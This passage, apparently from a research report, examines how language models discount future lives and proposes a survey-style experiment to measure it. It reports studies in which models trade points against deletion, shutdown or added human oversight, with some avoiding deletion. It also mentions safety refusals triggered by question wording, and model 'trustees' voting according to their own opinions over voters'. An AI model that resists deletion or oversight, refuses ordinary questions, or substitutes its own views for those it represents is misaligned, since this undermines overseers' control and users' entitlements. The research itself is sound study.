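An experiment designed for another purpose gives a more direct measure of a model's concern for future people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) examines how training a model on short stories about human characters changes the model's own behaviour. In one part, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a character defended giving priority either to safeguarding future generations (future-focused) or to people alive today (present-focused). Objects such as clothing and cups linked each character to either an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State.

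The researchers asked the models 16 open questions about moral priorities and counted the future-focused answers. They also gave the models 24 choices between a future-focused and a present-focused fictional charity, and measured the probability that a model chose the future-focused one.

| Model | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training on stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
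| Elite characters future-focused | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters present-focused | 21.1% | 44.8% |

Before the training, GPT-4.1 clearly favoured the present on both measures. This is the best available evidence on how an ordinary model treats the interests of future people in general terms, and it agrees with the public's answers in the telephone polls. But it covers only one model, first released in 2025, and the questions did not specify the number of people or the delay.

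The share of future-focused answers more than doubled when the future-focused characters in the stories came from elite universities. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's helpful assistant persona resembles people from elite universities more than other people, and so learns more from them. They think deference to prestigious sources is a less likely explanation, because earlier work found that a source's credibility had little effect on what a model came to believe through training.

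The row with randomly assigned universities matters more for measuring concern about the future. Those stories argued for both positions and linked neither to prestige. Training on them barely changed the model's answers to open questions, but it raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16 to 69 per cent. Even the model trained on stories in which elite characters argued for the present chose that charity far more often than the original model did. The researchers had seen similar shifts after training on neutral stories in other experiments, so some of the change probably did not come from the arguments.

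Judging by its choices, the training made this model strongly concerned with the future, but its answers about its principles showed no such change. So asking a model an open question about its priorities cannot substitute for giving it a choice, and a choice between charities can change for reasons that have little to do with future people.

The two positions also differ in how uncertain their benefits are. In one story, a future-focused character worries about small increases in the chance of disaster for a whole civilisation. In another, a present-focused character objects that concern for hypothetical populations means "stacking uncertainty on uncertainty". A model that preferred the charity for people alive today might therefore be avoiding a low chance of success, like the poll respondents who doubted the later programme.

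### Do the preferences hold together?

An exchange rate is meaningful only if a model's choices respond consistently to amounts. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested this with outcomes that might matter to an AI system itself. A model played a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, aiming to get as many as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. They varied the level of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times at each level.

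A model that weighs points against a penalty should choose 3 less often as the penalty grows. The researchers tested eight models in six versions each, for 48 combinations. In 23, the level of the penalty or reward had a statistically significant effect. But only five showed what the researchers considered meaningful coherence, either a gradual change or one clean switch of sufficient size. Another 17 showed a weaker or more erratic response, and 26 showed no trade-off.

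Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the 3 points until the chance of deletion reached 50 per cent, then stopped. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped as soon as there was any chance of deletion, but the chance of shutdown had no effect on its choices. The researchers told models that it was the final round to test whether they avoided penalties only to protect their future points. The answers did not change as a purely strategic player's would have.

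The models may be more coherent than the low figure of five in 48 suggests. The instructions told them to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 was following them perfectly, but the researchers counted it as making no trade-off. GPT-4o responded significantly in all six versions, but the researchers classed five of those responses as weak, mostly because the share choosing 3 did not fall steadily. For capability restrictions, that share still moved by 90 percentage points between the highest and lowest levels. The experiment does give good reason to check each model and each kind of outcome separately, because coherent choices about deletion would not have revealed how Opus 4.1 responded to shutdown, let alone how it weighs human lives.

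Choices about lives have looked more orderly. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes they sampled. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven more recent models, asking about policies and about saving people of different religions and nationalities and animals of different species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. A model can thus be consistent within one form of question even though its ratios change when the form changes.

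### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect the models' work outside the questionnaire. They had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked in either its top or bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

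The models did not write better for the outcomes they ranked highly, as they should have if the preferences worked as incentives. Leaving out ties, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the seven models wrote reliably better for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with no stated outcome.

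The models were able to write better, and the judges could detect the difference. Entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers added a plea for maximum effort, and 61.2 per cent when they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". The models also took account of what the prize's sponsor would fund when it was plainly harmful. In that case, their entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

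Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other tasks. This makes it less likely that a model with unequal exchange rates would work harder to save some people than others, but its recommendations might still favor some people. Similarly, a person can write an equally good essay for any sponsor and still have firm views on where the sponsor's money should go.

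There is some evidence that models' preferences affect their recommendations. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These choices were still hypothetical, though the models no longer had to pick a letter. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences while their performance on tasks mostly did not. An official who asks a model whether to fund a programme that saves lives now or one that saves more lives later is asking for advice of this kind.

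## Putting the survey question to a language model

No published experiment appears to have put the full survey question to a language model, varying both the number of lives saved later and the delay. Researchers have varied the delay in questions about money, and the number of lives in questions about saving people. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reviews earlier studies of models' time preferences and describes none that involves lives. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a single financial task and leave other kinds of choice to future work. Nobody has therefore measured a model's indifference point for future lives, although the experiment would need only existing methods and a few thousand short questions.

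### The question and its numbers

The best wording to start from is the one Cropper and colleagues used in their telephone polls, because people have already answered it at five time horizons. A model can receive the same words, including the opening forecast that without new programmes 100 people would die this year and 200 in 25 years, and answer with a single letter.

The follow-up question needs changing because the printed version changed the number of lives the later programme would save but not the forecast of deaths. A respondent who had just heard that 200 people would die might then hear that the programme would save 4,000. Researchers can ask a model about each number in a new conversation, with a matching forecast. Separate conversations also prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones, which happened in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

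The delay should always be written in the same form. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), a study of choices about money, gives delays in days where possible, because "in a year" has calendar associations that "in 365 days" does not. Questions about lives should likewise use "100 years from now" throughout, never "a century from now" or a date.

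At each horizon, the number of later lives should start below 100, because about a tenth of the public preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. The upper limit is harder to set. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of models' economic decisions, covers interest rates from 1 to 20 per cent a year and concentrates on sums close to the point of indifference. Its longest delay is five years, over which 20 per cent a year multiplies a sum by 2.5. The same rate multiplies it by 95 over 25 years and by 83 million over 100 years. At that rate, matching 100 lives now would take 8.3 billion lives a century later, roughly the world's population today. Researchers would have to stop at perhaps a million later lives, which corresponds to 9.2 per cent a year over a century, and report any higher indifference point only as more than a million.

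Some questions should multiply both numbers of lives by the same factor, for example offering 1,000 lives now against 2,000 later. If the model's indifference ratio changes, it has no single discount rate at that horizon. The test also guards against a bias found with money. According to *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, models represent large sums as closer in meaning to words about delay and the future. A similar association with large numbers of lives might bias a model towards the later programme.

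Each question should appear with its options in both orders. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested how order and labels affected GPT-4o's answers to 2,500 choices between life stories. The labels A and B caused little overall bias towards either position, while X and Y caused the most. Even with A and B, swapping the stories changed the probability of choosing a given story by about 28 percentage points on average when the model was less than 60 per cent certain, and by about 11 points when it was at least 80 per cent certain. Order therefore matters most near the indifference point, which is what this experiment would measure.

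### From answers to a discount rate

Suppose researchers ask a model about a 25-year horizon and collect 20 answers in each order for every number of later lives. The answers in this table are invented.

| Lives saved in 25 years, against 100 now | Chose later programme when listed first | Chose later programme when listed second | Share of all 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10% |
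| 200 | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 30% |
| 300 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 50% |
| 400 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 65% |
| 600 | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 80% |
| 900 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 90% |

The researchers can then fit the curve

P = 1 / (1 + (M/m)^s)

where P is the probability of choosing the later programme, m is the number of later lives per life now, M is the indifference point, and s sets how abruptly the choice changes. This is the logistic curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to choices about money, except that it uses the logarithm of the ratio, which suits numbers spread over such a wide range. Here M is 3 and s is about 2. At 600 later lives, for instance, the curve gives 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. The implied discount rate is ln 3 / 25, or 4.4 per cent a year.

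Fitting the two orders separately gives indifference points of a little over 2 and about 4, or discount rates of roughly 3 and 5.5 per cent a year. Researchers should report that range as well as the combined figure. More repetitions would make each share more precise, since a true share of 50 per cent can easily come out as 40 or 60 per cent when there are only 40 answers. But they would not correct a bias in the wording, so once the shares are reasonably stable, further questions are better used to test new wordings.

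A computer can fit a curve to almost any set of answers, even ones that make no sense. Tak and colleagues asked models about money and found that most, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delays and amounts as consistently as discounting requires. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should establish whether a model's moral choices have a consistent order before comparing them with people's.

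For the survey question, this means checking that the model chooses the later programme more often as that programme saves more lives. The model should also choose it less often as the delay grows, unless it gives later lives equal or greater weight. Questions that compare two later dates allow a further check. If a model finds 100 lives now as good as 200 in 25 years, and 200 in 25 years as good as 500 in 50, it should also find 100 now as good as 500 in 50. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both require this, and no discount curve can describe a model that fails the test.

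### Rival predictions

A model that counts all lives equally has an indifference point of 1 at every horizon, so it would choose 101 lives in 25 years over 100 now. One that matches the median poll respondent has an indifference point of about 6 at 25 years. A model might instead discount lives the way it discounts money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues obtained a k of 0.0016 per day for three models on Kirby's questionnaire about money. Since 25 years is 9,125 days, the hyperbolic formula gives

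1 + 0.0016 × 9,125 = 15.6

or about 16 later lives for each life now. The table extends these predictions to the other horizons and adds the curve for Kirby's human comparison group, whose k was 0.013.

| Horizon | All lives equal | Median in the polls | Models' money curve | People's money curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 25 |
| 10 years | 1 | 3 | 6.8 | 48 |
| 25 years | 1 | 6 | 16 | 120 |
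| 50 years | 1 | 11 | 30 | 238 |
| 100 years | 1 | 44 or 45 | 59 | 476 |

Looking at only one time horizon could easily lead to the wrong explanation, because the median respondent and the models' money curve differ by a factor of almost three at 25 years but are fairly close at 100.

The human money curve predicts that people would want about 120 lives saved 25 years from now for each life saved now, which is 20 times what the median respondent wanted. A rate measured with money over days and months therefore does not carry over to lives over decades. We have no reason to expect it to carry over any better for models, so 16 is a hypothesis to test rather than a forecast.

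Most of the error probably comes from the longer delay and larger stakes, not from the change from money to lives. At 5 years, the human curve predicts that people would want $25 for each dollar now, but respondents in the 1991 national survey wanted about $2.70, close to the 2.3 future lives they wanted for each life now. The shape of the curve matters even more. With a k of 0.0016, a dollar due in 100 days is worth 86 cents. Someone who discounted exponentially, taking off the same share every 100 days, would want about 760,000 lives saved in 25 years for each life saved now. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* found that models discount money exponentially, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted the more capable models better.

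Asking the same model about money at the same horizons would give a fairer comparison. *LLM economicus?* has already used delays of up to 50 years with older models, so such questions are feasible. Researchers could then see whether a model discounts lives differently from money, without extrapolating from delays of a few months.

### What could distort the answers

Cropper and colleagues published their medians in 1994, so a model may have learned them in training. Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a model chose between small sums of money. The model's explanation was that it had recognised a classic test of discounting and estimated an answer from how people commonly behave. This explanation may not describe what produced the choice, but a model could answer the question about lives in this way. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*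 offers some evidence that models do not simply repeat human answers, because the models it tested lacked some well-known features of human choices about money.

Researchers could test for copying by using horizons that do not appear in the polls, such as 17 or 60 years, and replacing pollution with another hazard. They could also ask the model in a separate conversation what the polls found. If it can state the medians but makes quite different choices, it is probably not copying them. A better control is to run a new survey and test the model before publishing the results, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with their life stories.

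A model may also assume, as some poll respondents did, that medicine will improve or that the later programme might fail. A second version of the question should therefore state that both programmes are certain to work, that nobody else will save either group, and that everyone the government does not save will die. Suppose the indifference point at 25 years is 6 with the original wording and 2 with these assurances. The implied rate falls from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, and the 4.4-point difference is due to assumptions about the future. Stating who will die also prevents a model from treating the options as two unrelated pieces of good news, which may be one cause of GPT-4o's very unequal exchange rates.

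Adding these sentences doesn't guarantee that a model will take them into account. Researchers can check by asking it in a separate conversation how many people will die at each date under each programme. An answer that assumes a later rescue despite the assurances would get the number wrong.

A model's refusal to answer can be mistaken for a moral position. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier study in which GPT-4o had given few utilitarian answers to the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person but save several others. Himmelreich found that the words "Should I…?" had triggered safety refusals. When the question began "Is it morally permissible…?" instead, 99 per cent of the model's answers were utilitarian. In the survey experiment, researchers should count refusals separately and never as choices to save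 lives now. They should also compare "Which program would you choose?" with a question about which programme is better.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models also tend to favour inaction and to answer "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas. The 1994 format avoids both problems because each option is a programme and neither answer means "no". Asking whether the government should give up the present programme for the later one would reintroduce both.

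One version of the question should let the model answer that the programmes are equally good. A model that counts all lives equally should give that answer when comparing 100 lives saved now with 100 saved later, but it should prefer saving 200 later to saving 100 now. If it answers "equally good" in both cases, it isn't comparing the two groups. Forcing it to choose a programme would then produce an indifference point that doesn't measure how it discounts future lives.

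Reasoning before answering can move a model's choices in either direction, as it did for the two Qwen models in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questions about money. Researchers should therefore fit separate curves to immediate and reasoned answers. The reasoned answers are probably more relevant to policy advice, since an official is unlikely to ask for a single-letter answer. But most existing results on lives come from immediate answers, so researchers also need those for comparison.

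These controls still use only one type of question, and Frederick found that the public's preference for the present often disappeared when he reworded it. Researchers should give the model his versions too. They could ask how many lives saved in 100 years would be as good as 100 saved this year, whether to save 300 people in one generation or 100 in each of three, and whether a death next year is worse than one in a century. An impartial model would answer 100 to the first question and rate the options in the other two as equal. If the model's answers instead change with the wording as people's do, it has probably learned the human pattern, including its inconsistencies, and its answer to the 1994 question is no better evidence of a settled view than the public's.

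### The model's own choice and its imitation of people

A language model could take "Which program would you choose?" as asking for the choice it would recommend or for a prediction of what a person would say. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used dilemmas about whether to report someone, and asked models separately what would be morally right, what people would do, and what the models themselves would decide. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions about people. Similarly, a model might give future lives the same weight as present ones while correctly predicting that most Americans would choose the programme that saves lives now.

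Abdel Haq and colleagues tested how well a model can imitate people. In March and April 2025, they gave about 3,000 Americans pairs of life stories, each a few paragraphs long, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American.

Two people who read the same pair of stories chose the same one 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, and 68 per cent when it reasoned first. People made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time when they saw a pair again four weeks later, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90 per cent of the time, so its higher agreement doesn't mean it knows people's preferences better than they do. After allowing for random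 answers and real differences in taste, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 92 per cent with it.

To answer the survey question as people do, a model must also match the size of their trade-off, which is harder. Abdel Haq and colleagues used the choices between stories to calculate how much people value a longer life relative to a higher income. GPT-5.4's valuation was 44 per cent higher than people's when it answered immediately, a gap that could be due to chance. It was 126 per cent higher when the model reasoned first, even though reasoning had improved its predictions of individual choices. With errors of these sizes, a model would put the public's indifference point at 25 years at about 9 or 14 instead of 6. A model could therefore predict most people's choices correctly and still estimate their discount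 rate poorly.

GPT-5.4 was playing an American, so its answers are not evidence of what it would choose without a role. The stories also concern a person's own life, not the lives of strangers in 25 years. In an experiment on future lives, researchers should put the question to a model once with no role and once after telling it that it is an adult American. In a separate conversation, they should ask it what share of Americans would choose each programme. They could compare the role-played answers and the estimated shares with a new survey, since there is no particular reason to expect a model playing an American today to answer like someone on the telephone in 1990.

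Asking for shares also tests whether the model can estimate how much people disagree. A model answering in a single role may only repeat the typical answer, and a more detailed role might not help. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and in one version also their attitudes to things like risk and time, but its answers did not match people's preferences meaningfully better.

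### Whose discount rate should a model use?

A model that chooses on other people's behalf could copy their choices or use its own judgment. Political theorists call a representative who votes as constituents would a delegate, and one who decides what would be best for them a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, applied this distinction to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They first used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be under each outcome in six successive five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers added up these scores as

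U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and gave the vote to the outcome with the higher total. With α at 1, the last five years count as much as the first. With α at 0.87, welfare is discounted at about 2.8 per cent a year, the rate at which 200 lives in 25 years are as good as 100 now. The researchers chose the values of α themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what rate the models would have used. (They also tried a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.)

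When the trustees gave heavy weight to the long term, their votes moved towards the models' own opinions. On issues that divide experts, GPT-4o voted in line with its own position 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent of the time as a trustee. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent. Across the models, agreement rose from 19 to 62 per cent for imaginary Republicans but fell slightly for Democrats, from 92 to 86 per cent.

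Trustees also tended to agree more with expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and carbon emissions. This doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because every model agreed with the experts on these subjects, and the votes would have moved the same way if the trustees had simply followed their own opinions. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had understood their interests.

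A model acting as the public's delegate would choose saving 100 lives now over saving 200 in 25 years, as most Maryland respondents did. The argument for this is democratic, since the programmes use public money. But many of the respondents who always chose the present expected technical progress to save the later victims. If nothing else will save those people, a delegate that copies the respondents' choice also copies their mistake, which they might want corrected. The delegate would also have to decide which version of the question best represents the public, and the answers of Frederick's respondents would often have led it to a different choice.

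A trustee might not treat future people equally either. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, each trustee considers one living voter over 30 years, so a person born in 2060 is not counted even when α is 1. A model will count that person only if someone decides it should act for future people as well as today's voters. There are strong ethical arguments for that decision, but a company that builds it into a widely used model would be making it for many governments at once. Fulay and colleagues warn that trustee-like systems could give model providers great power and make decisions more uniform.

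Official discount rates have the advantage that governments publish them and voters can object to them. An analyst preparing a federal regulation needs results at 3 and 7 per cent, whatever rate the model would choose. But the American rates changed in 2023 and again in 2025, and Britain's Treasury and NICE discount the same year of health at different rates. Following official rates therefore makes a model's choices easier to predict and check, but it doesn't ensure that they are right.

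The appropriate discount rate depends on what the user has asked for. A model predicting survey answers should discount as the public does, and a model completing a regulator's calculation should use the regulator's rate. If an official asks only which programme to fund, the model should state any rate it uses. It can explain that, if both programmes are certain to work, saving 200 people in 25 years is better than saving 100 now at any yearly rate below 2.8 per cent. It can then give the reasons for using a higher or lower rate.
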